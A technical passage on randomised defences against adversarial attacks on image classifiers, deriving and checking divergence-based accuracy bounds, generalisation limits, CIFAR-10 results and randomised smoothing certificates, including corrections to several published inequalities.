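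The advantage is that Δ depends only on the layers before the noise, while bounds on how much a deterministic network can magnify a change usually grow with every layer. But Δ can be hard to compute, and simple upper bounds may be much too high. For example, if each of the first two layers magnifies a change by at most a factor of 3, then Δ is at most 9r, and a designer using that bound needs nine times as much noise as at the input for the same guarantee.

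Larger noise at a hidden layer does not necessarily hide more of the image. If a network multiplies all its hidden values by 10, noise of a fixed size becomes ten times weaker relative to those values. The bound accounts for this because it depends on the ratio Δ/σ, and Δ also becomes ten times larger.

### Other kinds of noise

The 2019 theorem also covers noise from a broad class of distributions called exponential families. Their densities have the form

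exp(⟨t(z), θ⟩ − u(θ) + k(z)),

where θ is a list of parameters, t and k are fixed functions, ⟨t(z), θ⟩ is their scalar product, and u makes the total probability equal 1. Suppose that moving z by a distance δ changes t by at most ω_t(δ) and k by at most ω_k(δ), wherever z is. Pinot and colleagues then show that, for every order β,

D_β(m(x), m(x′)) ≤ ‖θ‖ · ω_t(Δ) + ω_k(Δ).

The proof takes the log ratio of the two densities at a single point. The term u(θ) cancels, leaving a change in t, multiplied by θ, plus a change in k. The assumptions limit both changes at every point, so the right-hand side bounds the maximum log ratio, which is the Rényi divergence of infinite order. It also bounds the divergence of every lower order, because Rényi divergence never falls as β increases.

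Laplace noise, for example, has density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₁/b), where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and b sets the scale. Here t(z) = ‖z‖₁, θ = −1/b and k is constant. Moving z by an ℓ₁ distance of Δ changes t by at most Δ, so the bound is Δ/b.

Gaussian noise also belongs to an exponential family, but its t includes the squares of the noise values. Moving z by a given distance changes its square more when z is further from zero, so no limit ω_t holds for every z. Pinot and colleagues point out in a footnote that the Gaussian therefore needs its own proof. Its Rényi bound grows without limit as β increases.

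For a single number that the attacker shifts by r, we can calculate the divergence between the two noisy values exactly.

| Noise | Total variation | Kullback-Leibler | Maximum log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −w to w (r ≤ 2w) | r/2w | infinite | infinite |
| Laplace, scale b | 1 − e^(−r/2b) | r/b + e^(−r/b) − 1 | r/b |
| Gaussian, standard deviation σ | 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1 | r²/2σ² | infinite |

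Uniform noise, which produced the gentle ramp, gives a total variation distance of 0.1 when w = 0.1 and r = 0.02. Its Rényi divergence is infinite, however, because each noisy input can take some values that the other cannot. Laplace noise is the only one of the three with a finite maximum log ratio, but the lower-order divergences can be much smaller than that ratio. At r = 0.1b, the maximum log ratio is 0.1, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence is only 0.005.

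## How much accuracy an attack can remove

Noise keeps the output distributions at nearby inputs similar, and the tolerance ε specifies how similar. Pinot and colleagues use ε to derive three limits on the number of extra errors an attack can cause. All three assume the sampling rule and count the answer at x + τ as correct if it matches c(x), the correct label of the original input. Below, R is the ordinary risk and R_adv is the adversarial risk at budget r.

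### The total variation bound

If m satisfies the everywhere version of the definition with total variation tolerance ε, then

R_adv ≤ R + ε.

We have already seen that the probability of a wrong label can differ by at most ε between two inputs within the budget of each other. With both answers judged by c(x), this means that for every τ within the budget

L(m(x + τ), c(x)) ≤ L(m(x), c(x)) + ε.

The right-hand side does not depend on τ, so the inequality also holds for the worst τ. Averaging over x gives the result. The proof uses no properties of the network, the data or the attacker's method.

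The bound is tight only if the attack reduces accuracy by the full ε on every input. The gentle ramp has ε = 0.1 and an ordinary risk of 5%, so the bound allows a risk of up to 15% under attack, but the actual risk is 7.2%. Accuracy falls by the full 0.1 only on the fifth of inputs within 0.1 of the boundary. It falls by less on inputs slightly further away and doesn't change on the rest.

A similar bound holds for the 2019 version of the definition, which lets a share γ of inputs violate the tolerance. An attack can raise the error at those inputs by at most 1, so R_adv ≤ R + ε + γ. For the sharp threshold, we can take ε = 0 and γ = 0.04. The bound is then 4%, which equals the threshold's adversarial risk.

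### The multiplicative Rényi bound

If m satisfies the definition for the Rényi divergence of order β > 1, then

R_adv ≤ (e^ε · R)^((β − 1)/β).

The proof starts from the limit that a Rényi bound puts on the probability of any set of labels. Let q be the distribution at x and p the distribution at x + τ. For a set S of labels, Hölder's inequality gives

Σ pₖ = Σ (pₖ/qₖ) qₖ ≤ [ Σ qₖ (pₖ/qₖ)^β ]^(1/β) · [ Σ qₖ ]^((β − 1)/β),

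where the sum in the first bracket runs over all labels and the other sums run over S. The first factor equals e^(D_β(p, q)·(β − 1)/β), which is at most e^(ε(β − 1)/β). If S contains every wrong label, this inequality limits the loss at x + τ by a power of the loss at x.

The power (β − 1)/β is below 1, so the function t^((β − 1)/β) is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. The loss under attack, averaged over x, is therefore at most (e^ε · R)^((β − 1)/β).

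At β = 1 the exponent is zero and the bound is 1, so the bound is uninformative for a Kullback-Leibler tolerance. At β = ∞ the bound becomes e^ε · R. For example, Laplace noise of scale b has a maximum log ratio of at most 0.1 against an attacker with an ℓ₁ budget of 0.1b. An ordinary risk of 0.05 can then rise to at most about 0.055, whereas the total variation bound allows about 0.10.

Under a multiplicative bound, a classifier that makes no errors on clean inputs also makes none under attack. The total variation bound would still allow an error of ε.

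### Comparing the bounds on one case

Suppose the ordinary risk is 0.05 and the system adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of twice the budget r. The total variation tolerance is then 2Φ(0.25) − 1 = 0.197, and the first bound gives 0.05 + 0.197 = 0.247.

Gaussian noise satisfies a Rényi bound for every finite order at once, with ε = βr²/2σ², so we may choose the order that gives the lowest result. Setting the derivative to zero gives

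β = (σ/r) · √(2 log(1/R)),

and with this order the bound simplifies to

R_adv ≤ exp( −( √(log(1/R)) − r/(√2·σ) )² ),

as long as the chosen β is above 1. Here the best order is about 4.9, and the bound is 0.150.

The exact limit for Gaussian noise comes from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests. Consider all sets of noisy images that have probability q when the noise is centred at x. The lemma identifies the set that has the highest probability when the noise is centred at x + τ. It consists of the points where the ratio of the second density to the first is highest, which for Gaussian noise is everything beyond a flat surface perpendicular to τ. The highest possible loss at x + τ is therefore f(q) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ), where q is the loss at x. This function is concave, so Jensen's inequality again lets us replace the losses with their average:

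R_adv ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(R) + r/σ).

In the example this gives 0.126. A classifier can reach this value if its boundary is flat and every input lies 1.645σ from it on the correct side. Each input then has an error of 0.05, and a step of σ/2 towards the boundary raises that error to 0.126.

| Ordinary risk | Exact limit | Rényi, best β | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.207 |
| 0.05 | 0.126 | 0.150 | 0.247 |
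| 0.20 | 0.366 | 0.433 | 0.397 |
| 0.40 | 0.597 | 0.695 | 0.597 |

The total variation bound adds 0.197 in every row. An attack can add that much only when the original error is about 0.40, where the noise puts most probability near the decision boundary. At an original error of 0.05, the exact limit adds 0.076. The Rényi bound shrinks with the ordinary risk, so it follows the exact limit more closely for accurate classifiers. Here it is tighter than the total variation bound when the ordinary risk is below about 15%.

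All of these bounds use only the average error, but the accuracy an attack can remove also depends on how the errors are spread across inputs. If the same risk of 0.05 comes from an error of 0.5 on a tenth of the inputs and no error on the rest, the exact limit applied input by input gives 0.069. Jensen's inequality holds with equality only if all inputs have the same error, as in the flat-boundary example.

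### Why the function must be concave

Pinot and colleagues mention this more general type of bound in a remark. They state that R_adv ≤ f(R) if the probability of every set of labels at one input is at most f of its probability at any input within the budget. But they require f to be convex, and Jensen's inequality then runs in the opposite direction to the one the bound needs. Their 2022 journal version has the same requirement.

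A small example shows that the remark fails as written. There are two labels and two pairs of possible inputs. The inputs in each pair are within the budget of each other, and the pairs are far apart. The classifier's errors are 0 and 0.2 on the first pair, and 0.8 and 1 on the second. The data distribution produces only the lower-error input from each pair, with equal probability. The ordinary risk is then 0.4 and the adversarial risk is 0.6.

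Now let f be piecewise linear, with f(0) = 0.2, f(1) = 1.3 and a single breakpoint at f(0.4) = 0.4. This function is convex and satisfies the remark's condition for every set of labels at every pair of inputs. But f(R) = f(0.4) = 0.4, which is below the adversarial risk of 0.6.

The slip may come from the variant of differential privacy that the remark cites. That variant describes a pair of distributions by a convex curve that bounds an error probability from below. Subtracting the curve from 1 gives a concave upper bound. The multiplicative Rényi theorem is unaffected, because its function is concave and its proof applies Jensen's inequality correctly.

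### The entropy bound

The third bound is additive and uses the Shannon entropy of the output distribution, H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 when one label is certain and log K when all K labels are equally likely. For a classifier that meets a Rényi tolerance of ε at any order β ≥ 1,

R_adv ≤ R + 1 − e^(−ε) · E[ e^(−H(m(x))) ].

This bound was the main accuracy guarantee of Pinot and colleagues in 2019, but it can be very loose. Suppose the output distribution is (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) at every input, so ε = 0 and no attack has any effect. The entropy is 0.80 and e^(−0.80) is 0.45, so the bound on the increase in risk is still 1 − 0.45 = 0.55.

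The excess comes from two steps in the proof:

1. Draw one label at x and another at x + τ. If the attack turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the two labels differ, so the increase in error is at most the probability that they differ. The proof draws the labels independently, which makes this probability 1 − Σ pₖqₖ, where p is now the distribution at x and q the distribution at x + τ. In the example it is 0.46, although the distributions are identical.
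2. Jensen's inequality gives Σ pₖqₖ ≥ exp(Σ pₖ log qₖ). The exponent equals −D₁(p, q) − H(p), which brings in the divergence and the entropy. In the example this step raises the bound from 0.46 to 0.55.

The first step holds for any way of drawing the two labels together, as long as each keeps its own distribution. If we draw them so that they agree as often as possible, they differ with probability equal to the total variation distance, which gives the first theorem again with no entropy term. In the supplement to their 2019 paper, Pinot and colleagues gave a total variation bound but again drew the labels independently, so the bound allows an increase of ε + 1 − E[ Σ pₖ² ]. Their 2021 theorem reduces this to ε.

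With heavy noise, the output approaches a uniform guess and the entropy approaches log K. The bound on the increase then tends to 1 − 1/K, or 0.9 for ten labels, while the actual increase tends to zero. (The 2019 paper states that both risks tend to 1/K in this limit, but 1/K is the accuracy. The risks tend to 1 − 1/K.)

The entropy bound can still be tighter than the total variation bound when the noise is large compared with the budget and the classifier is nearly certain at most inputs. For R = 0.05 and r = σ/2, the Kullback-Leibler tolerance is 0.125 and the total variation bound is 0.247. If the classifier is almost certain everywhere and nearly always wrong on just 5% of inputs, the entropy bound is close to 0.168. If every input instead has an error of 0.05, all on one wrong label, the entropy bound is 0.326. Once r exceeds about 0.96σ, the total variation bound is tighter whatever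 the entropy.

### Learning from a finite sample

The inequalities so far start from R, the risk over the whole data distribution. A learner has only n training examples, so it can calculate just the training risk R_S, the average loss on those examples. Pinot and colleagues therefore also bound the generalisation gap, R − R_S, for all classifiers that meet a total variation tolerance of ε.

They use the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of classifiers can fit random noise. Give each training example a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then choose the classifier in the class whose losses have the largest sum after multiplication by the signs, and divide that sum by n. The complexity 𝕽 is the average of the result over the random signs. A standard theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

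R − R_S ≤ 2𝕽 + 3√( log(2/δ) / 2n ).

For the classifiers that meet the tolerance, Pinot and colleagues prove

𝕽 ≤ √(NK/n) + ε.

Here K is the number of labels and N is the covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius r that together contain all the training inputs.

The proof replaces each training input with the centre of its ball. The input and the centre are at most r apart, so this changes the loss by at most ε. Examples in the same ball with the same correct label then have the same loss, so only NK different values remain. The random signs in a group of g such examples mostly cancel and leave a sum of about √g. Adding up the groups gives at most √(NKn), and dividing by n gives the first term.

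The summary of results in the paper gives the additive part of the generalisation gap as ε. But the theorem doubles the complexity, so this derivation gives 2ε. Adding another ε for the attack leads to a bound that uses only training errors without an attack:

R_adv ≤ R_S + 2√(NK/n) + 3ε + 3√( log(2/δ) / 2n ).

This would be useful because the adversarial risk on the training set is hard to calculate, since nobody can find the worst perturbation of each image exactly. Whether the bound is informative depends on N. In the one-dimensional example, 25 intervals of length 0.04 cover all inputs between 0 and 1, so N is 25. With two labels and 5,000 examples, √(NK/n) is 0.1.

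For images, the covering number N can be too large for the bound to be useful. With ten labels and 50,000 training images, √(NK/n) is 0.1 only if 50 balls of radius r contain all the images. If no two images are within 2r of each other, each needs its own ball, so N = n and the term is √10, or about 3.2. The bound is then uninformative, because a risk cannot exceed 1.

In the worst case, the data fill the whole space [0, 1]^d, and N grows exponentially with the number of dimensions d, as (1/r)^d. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and d = 3,072, covering the space takes about 10^3,700 balls. N can never exceed n, so a learner would need roughly that many images before the term began to fall. Pinot and colleagues conclude that the bound gives no meaningful insight for high dimensions and small budgets. They leave open whether a narrower class of classifiers would allow a better bound.

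If the data lie close to a low-dimensional surface, N may stay fixed as n grows, and the first term then shrinks like 1/√n. This appears to conflict with a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues, who found a classification problem where a fixed number of examples is enough without an attacker, but the required number grows with √d under an ℓ∞ attacker. Pinot and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict to the covering number, which they take as given in their bound and which is large when the data are spread out.

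### Guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR images

Once a network has been trained, a test set gives an estimate of R, so the generalisation bound is not needed. Subtracting ε from the measured accuracy gives an estimate of the guaranteed accuracy under attack.

Pinot and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 32 × 32-pixel colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. They trained a WideResNet image network with 28 layers and a widening factor of 10 for 200 passes over the training data. The system added Gaussian noise to each image in both training and testing. Pinot and colleagues had explained in 2019 that adding noise only in testing ruins accuracy, because the test images then differ from those used to train the network.

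For CIFAR-10, the 2021 abstract reports a clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack) of over 0.82 and a guaranteed accuracy of 0.45 against an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5. The paper does not state which noise level produced each figure. To check whether one model could have both, the table subtracts the total variation tolerance, 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1, from each clean accuracy that Pinot and colleagues published in 2019 for the same type of network.

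| Noise σ | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Guaranteed at r = 0.1 | at r = 0.25 | at r = 0.5 | at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.267 | none | none | none |
| 0.20 | 0.913 | 0.716 | 0.445 | 0.124 | none |
| 0.32 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.572 | 0.311 | none |
| 0.50 | 0.824 | 0.744 | 0.627 | 0.441 | 0.141 |

Only σ = 0.5 gives a guarantee close to 0.45 at r = 0.5, and its clean accuracy is 0.824. The 0.45 and 0.824 figures therefore probably come from the same model, though the guarantee calculated from these numbers is 0.44. Using the exact Gaussian limit raises the calculated guarantee to 0.47 without changing the network.

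The misprint in the Rényi bound for Gaussian noise, 2σ in place of 2σ², also appears in the formula that the 2021 paper gives for its plot of guaranteed accuracy. The plot uses the smaller of two limits on the lost accuracy, one from total variation and one from entropy. At r = σ = 0.5, the total variation limit is 0.383. With the correct formula, the entropy limit is at least 1 − e^(−0.5) = 0.393, so it cannot improve the guarantee.

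With the misprint, the entropy limit could be as low as 0.221. The plotted guarantee would then be 0.45 if the average of e^(−H) were about 0.80, which is plausible for such a network. It would also be 0.45 under the total variation bound if the clean accuracy in 2021 was 0.833. It is unclear from the paper's text which formula the plot uses.

The misprint would matter little at this point on the plot, but it could matter much more at lower noise. With σ = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the correct limits allow a loss of 0.789, but the misprinted formula could give as little as 0.465.

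These budgets are also smaller than they look, because the 2019 experiments used pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of the more common 0 to 1. If the 2021 experiments used the same range, a budget of 0.5 corresponds to 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. An attacker with that budget can change one colour value of one pixel by a quarter of its range, or spread a change of the same ℓ₂ size over the image.

The guarantees are weaker on CIFAR-100. With σ = 0.5, the clean accuracy in 2019 was 0.553, against 0.791 for a network without noise. The total variation bound then guarantees an accuracy of 0.317 at r = 0.3 and 0.170 at r = 0.5. Pinot and colleagues describe the guarantees as insufficient for budgets above 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on CIFAR-100.

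### Does randomisation control the trade-off?

Earlier research had suggested that making a classifier more robust lowers its ordinary accuracy. Pinot and colleagues argue that their first theorem challenges this view, because ε limits how much accuracy an attack can remove. In the preprint, they wrote that for some classes of randomised classifiers "precision is not conflicting with robustness", but they dropped that phrase from the journal version. In both versions, they say that the result controls the trade-off but does not avoid it.

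The adversarial risk is the sum of the ordinary risk and the risk that the attack adds. The theorem uses ε to limit only the added risk. Random guessing among K classes, for example, meets ε = 0 but has an ordinary risk of 1 − 1/K.

In the CIFAR-10 table, raising the noise level σ from 0.05 to 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by 12.6 percentage points, but the most accuracy an attacker with r = 0.25 can remove falls from 99 points to 20. At r = 0.1, however, the best guarantee in the table is at σ = 0.32, because adding more noise loses more accuracy than it protects. A designer therefore has to choose σ for a particular attack budget r.

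### Accuracy under actual attacks

A guarantee is a lower limit, so a network may do better against practical attacks. Pinot and colleagues tested this in 2019 with two main attacks on CIFAR-10. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly moves the image in the direction that increases the network's error, here within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small ℓ₂ change that alters the label, without a fixed budget. Both attacks averaged over 80 random draws of the noise at every step. They compared the results with those of adversarial training, which trains a deterministic network on attacked images.

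| Defence | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.873 | 0.456 | 0.468 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.32 | 0.876 | 0.566 | 0.512 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.5 | 0.824 | 0.587 | 0.489 |
| Laplace noise, 0.32 | 0.891 | 0.576 | 0.502 |
| Laplace noise, 0.5 | 0.846 | 0.589 | 0.479 |

The noisy networks were more accurate than adversarially trained ones under both attacks, by up to 13 percentage points for PGD and by 1 to 4 points for Carlini-Wagner. The theorems do not support these figures, because an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 allows an ℓ₂ change of up to 3.3, and with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 the total variation bound then allows an accuracy loss of up to 0.999.

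The attacks also seem not to have been very strong. The network without any defence kept an accuracy of 0.384 under PGD, though the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced it to 0.034. On CIFAR-100 with Gaussian noise of 0.05, accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack was 0.357 after 20 steps but 0.410 after 60, although a longer search should reduce accuracy at least as much. The longer search may find smaller changes that only just cross the boundary and often fail when the network draws new noise. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over many more than 80 draws would weaken their results, although no attack could push the accuracy below the proven bound.

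In another experiment, the noise was added after the first layer instead of to the image. With Gaussian noise at a level of 1.55, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 0.900 without an attack and 0.526 under PGD. That level is about three times the highest used on the image, though the two scales are not directly comparable.

On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs with 1,000 classes, Gaussian noise of 0.1 reduced clean accuracy from about 0.80 to 0.625. The noisy network's accuracy was 0.301 under the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 0.100 for an earlier adversarially trained network. But under PGD, its accuracy was only 0.061, compared with 0.239 for the adversarially trained network.

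## Drawing a label or reporting the most likely one

The bounds on lost accuracy assume the sampling rule, which draws the reported label at random from m(x). The same divergence bound gives a different guarantee under the mode rule, which reports the most probable label. An attack can slightly reduce the sampling rule's accuracy at any input, whereas it has no effect on the mode rule where one label is clearly the most probable, but can change the reported label where the top two have similar probabilities.

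### When the most likely label cannot change

Let p₁ be the probability of the most likely label at x, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Suppose m satisfies the everywhere version of the definition with total variation tolerance ε. If

p₁ > p₂ + 2ε,

the mode rule reports the same label at x and at every x′ within the budget. Pinot and colleagues call this property mode preservation.

The proof uses the fact that total variation distance limits the change in the probability of any set of labels, including any single label. At x′ the leading label therefore still has probability at least p₁ − ε, and every other label has at most p₂ + ε. The condition makes p₁ − ε larger than p₂ + ε.

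The factor of 2 is necessary because moving ε of probability from the most likely label to the second most likely changes the distribution by a total variation distance of exactly ε, but narrows the gap between their probabilities by 2ε.

In the three-label example, the gap at x is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, so any tolerance below 0.25 guarantees that the correct first label remains the most likely. The accuracy of the sampling rule still falls from 0.70 to 0.62.

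Pinot and colleagues state the condition with "at least" instead of "more than" in both the preprint and the 2022 journal version, but a gap of exactly 2ε is not enough. With ε = 0.1, the distribution (0.6, 0.4) has this gap and can move to (0.5, 0.5), where the two labels tie and the reported label depends on how the system breaks ties. The published proof shows that the label that was originally most probable remains at least as probable as any other, but another label can still tie with it.

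The table compares the two rules for several changes that a tolerance of 0.1 allows. The first label is correct in every row.

| Probabilities at x | Probabilities at x′ | Accuracy, sampling rule | Accuracy, mode rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.62, 0.26, 0.12) | 0.70 to 0.62 | stays at 1 |
| (0.90, 0.10) | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.90 to 0.80 | stays at 1 |
| (0.60, 0.40) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.60 to 0.50 | 1 to a tie |
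| (0.55, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.55 to 0.45 | 1 to 0 |
| (0.30, 0.70) | (0.20, 0.80) | 0.30 to 0.20 | stays at 0 |

In the last row, mode preservation holds even though the most likely label is wrong, because the property depends only on the gap between the labels' probabilities, not on which label is correct.

There is a similar result for Rényi divergence of order β > 1. With strict inequality, the condition is

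p₁^(β/(β − 1)) > e^((2 − 1/β)ε) · p₂^((β − 1)/β).

As β goes to infinity, the condition becomes p₁ > e^(2ε) p₂, the test Lecuyer and colleagues use in PixelDP when δ = 0. At low orders, the condition can be much too strict. For probabilities (0.6, 0.4) and β = 2, it fails even when ε = 0, because it requires 0.36 to exceed 0.63. Yet the distributions at x and x′ are then identical, so the mode cannot change.

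### A bound that holds for only one of the rules

Pinot and colleagues also used mode preservation to limit the attacker's gain, which is the adversarial risk minus the ordinary risk. Equation 16 of their 2021 preprint states that

R_adv − R ≤ P[ the most likely label at x is correct and p₁ < p₂ + 2ε ].

They conclude that an attacker can cause errors only at inputs where the classifier is already inaccurate.

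This is true of the mode rule, apart from ties. An attack on the mode rule gains something only if the reported label is correct at x and wrong at x′, and mode preservation rules this out wherever the gap exceeds 2ε. Replacing "<" with "≤" also covers ties. Where the gap is at most 2ε, the classifier is also unreliable in Pinot and colleagues' sense. The runner-up's probability is at most 1 − p₁, so p₁ is at most 0.5 + ε, and a label drawn at random is wrong with probability at least 0.5 − ε.

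But the risks in Equation 16 are those of m itself. The paper defines these risks with sampled labels, and the inequality is false for sampled labels. The gentle ramp from 0.4 to 0.6, which meets ε = 0.1 for r = 0.02, is a counterexample. Suppose all inputs are either 0.42, where A is correct, or 0.58, where B is correct.

At 0.42 the classifier's probabilities are (0.9, 0.1), so the gap between them is 0.8, far above 2ε = 0.2. By symmetry the same is true at 0.58, so the right-hand side of Equation 16 is zero. But an attacker who moves the input from 0.42 to 0.44 changes the probabilities to (0.8, 0.2), and the attack raises the sampling rule's error from 0.1 to 0.2 on every input.

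The journal version repeats the inequality (numbered 18) and the conclusion. The correct bound for the sampling rule is the earlier theorem, R_adv ≤ R + ε, which holds whatever the gaps are. That theorem fails for the mode rule. If the classifier gives the correct label probability 0.55 and the other label 0.45 on every input, and the attacker can swap these probabilities, the mode rule's error rate rises from 0 to 1, although ε is only 0.1.

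If the inputs are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mode rule turns the gentle ramp into the sharp threshold at 0.5. The gap is at most 0.2 only for inputs within 0.02 of this boundary, so the corrected bound on the attacker's gain is 4 percentage points, and the attacker achieves exactly that. Under the sampling rule the attacker gains only 2.2 percentage points, although the total error is higher.

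### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing applies the mode rule to a classifier h with Gaussian noise added to its input. Mode preservation therefore gives a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation can change the reported label.

For example, suppose σ = 0.5 and the top two labels have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The gap is 0.8, so ε must be below 0.4. Gaussian noise has a total variation tolerance of 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1, which is below 0.4 when r is less than about 0.52.

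Cohen and colleagues obtain a larger radius because they use the exact limit on how much Gaussian noise lets each probability change. At distance r the leader's probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ), and the runner-up's is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + r/σ). These limits meet when r equals

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where R now stands for the certified radius. In the example R is 0.64. At a distance of 0.52, where the total variation argument stops, the runner-up's probability can have risen from 0.1 only to 0.41.

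The next table gives the certified radius for two labels and σ = 0.5. The Rényi column uses whichever order gives the largest radius.

| Probability of the top label | Total variation | Rényi | Exact Gaussian limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.126 | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| 0.70 | 0.253 | 0.175 | 0.262 |
| 0.90 | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.641 |
| 0.99 | 0.659 | 0.625 | 1.163 |
| 0.999 | 0.673 | 0.769 | 1.545 |

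Total variation gives a nearly exact certified radius when the top two labels have similar probabilities, but that radius can never exceed 1.35σ, which is 0.674 here. The gap between two labels' probabilities cannot exceed 1, so ε has to be below 0.5 however high the top probability is. The exact radius grows without limit as the top probability approaches 1.

Cohen and colleagues prove that R is the largest radius that anyone can certify from p₁ and p₂ alone. For any perturbation longer than R, some classifier h has the same probabilities at x but a different mode at the perturbed input. This worst-case classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. A real network's boundary is usually less favourable to the attacker, so its true radius can be larger. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a version of projected gradient descent, and changed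 the label within 1.5R for 17% of the certified images and within 2R for 53%.

Pinot and colleagues consider randomised smoothing somewhat restrictive because it covers only distributions produced by adding noise. Mode preservation works for any randomised classifier with a known tolerance, including one that picks among several networks. Gaussian noise is more practical in one respect, because a formula gives the tolerance for any network.

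### Estimating the most likely label

A real system has to estimate the mode from a finite number of noisy runs. Cohen and colleagues give one procedure for predicting a label and another for certifying a radius.

The prediction procedure runs the network n times and counts the labels. It then tests whether the most frequent label's lead over the second could be due to chance, as one would test whether a coin is fair. If the lead is large enough, the procedure returns the top label; otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a label other than the network's most probable one is at most α, which the designer chooses.

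With two labels, 100 runs and α = 0.001, the top label needs at least 67 votes. If its true probability is 0.62, it reaches 67 only about 18% of the time, so the system usually abstains even though the mode is well defined. With 1,000 runs, the same label needs about 553 votes and almost always gets them. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 runs, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

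An attacker can exploit abstention. A perturbation slightly shorter than R cannot change the most likely label, but it may push the top two probabilities so close together that the system abstains most of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the most likely label keeps a margin over the others. For σ = 0.5 and probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, that label remains the most likely up to a distance of 0.64, and its probability stays at or above 0.62 up to a distance of 0.49. The total variation bound gives such a margin directly, because the gap at x′ is at least the gap at x minus 2ε.

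The certification procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network a small number of times, such as 100, and guess that the most frequent label is the mode.
2. Run it many more times, such as 100,000, and compute a lower confidence limit for the probability of that label.
3. If the limit is above 0.5, put it in place of p₁, use 1 minus the limit for p₂, and return the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The third step simplifies the statistics but gives a smaller radius when there are more than two labels. For probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and σ = 0.5, the exact formula gives a radius of 0.34, while replacing 0.20 with 1 − 0.70 = 0.30 gives 0.26.

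Sampling error reduces the radius further. If the top label wins 90% of 1,000 runs, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001 is about 0.56, and with 100,000 runs it is about 0.63. Even if every run returns the same label, the lower limit on that label's probability is only α^(1/n). The largest radius the procedure can certify is therefore 3.81σ with 100,000 runs and 3.20σ with 10,000.

Each certificate can be wrong with probability up to α, so certifying 10,000 test images at α = 0.001 could produce up to ten false certificates on average. Certification also takes much longer than prediction. In 2019, certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet on a single graphics card, whereas a prediction from 100 runs on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds.

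### A random voter and a majority vote

We can also compare the two rules by treating each possible random draw as a voter. The sampling rule reports the label chosen by one random voter, and the mode rule reports the label with the most votes. The mode rule's risk is at most twice the sampling rule's, a long-standing result in learning theory. This holds because when the mode rule is wrong about an input, at least half the voters are wrong about it, so a random voter is wrong there with probability at least 1/2.

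In *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021) extend this to perturbed inputs for problems with two labels. They replace the worst-case attacker with random perturbations, whose distribution may depend on the input, and define two risks. The averaged risk is the probability that one random perturbation causes an error. The averaged-max risk is the probability that at least one of n random perturbations does. They prove that, under either definition, the majority vote has at most twice the risk of a random voter.

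The argument also works for the worst perturbation and for any number of labels. If the mode is wrong at some x′ within the budget, another label is at least as likely as the correct one, so the correct label has probability at most 1/2. The sampling rule then has an error of at least 1/2 at that same x′. Averaging over inputs gives

R_adv(mode rule) ≤ 2 · R_adv(sampling rule).

The two sides of the inequality are equal if the attacker can raise the error to exactly 1/2 on some inputs, with ties counting as errors, and cannot cause any error on the rest. For accurate classifiers, the mode rule's error is often far below this bound. In the earlier Gaussian example where every input has an error of 0.05, an attacker with a budget of σ/2 can raise the sampling rule's error to 0.126, so the inequality limits the mode rule's error to 0.252. The mode rule makes no errors in this case, because the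 correct label remains the most likely one under any perturbation shorter than 1.645σ.

No similar inequality holds in the other direction. With ten labels, the correct one could have probability 0.11 and each of the others about 0.099. The mode rule is then always right, while the sampling rule is wrong 89% of the time.

The factor of 2 applies to the total risk, not to the attacker's gain. If an attack changes the label probabilities at every input from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), with the correct label listed first, the sampling rule's error rises from 0.49 to 0.51 and the mode rule's rises from 0 to 1. The inequality still holds because 1 is less than twice 0.51.

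Results for random perturbations can also understate the worst-case risk. Viallard and colleagues prove that the averaged risk is at most the averaged-max risk, which is at most the worst-case risk, and they describe the averaged risk as optimistic. For the sharp threshold with r = 0.02, the worst-case risk is 4%. One uniformly random perturbation causes an error with probability 1%, and at least one of ten does so with probability 3.3%.

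They bound the difference between the worst-case and averaged risks by the total variation distance between the randomly perturbed inputs and the worst perturbed inputs. For a finite set of images and noise with a continuous distribution, this distance is 1, so the bound is uninformative. It becomes useful if the random perturbations closely resemble the worst ones.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

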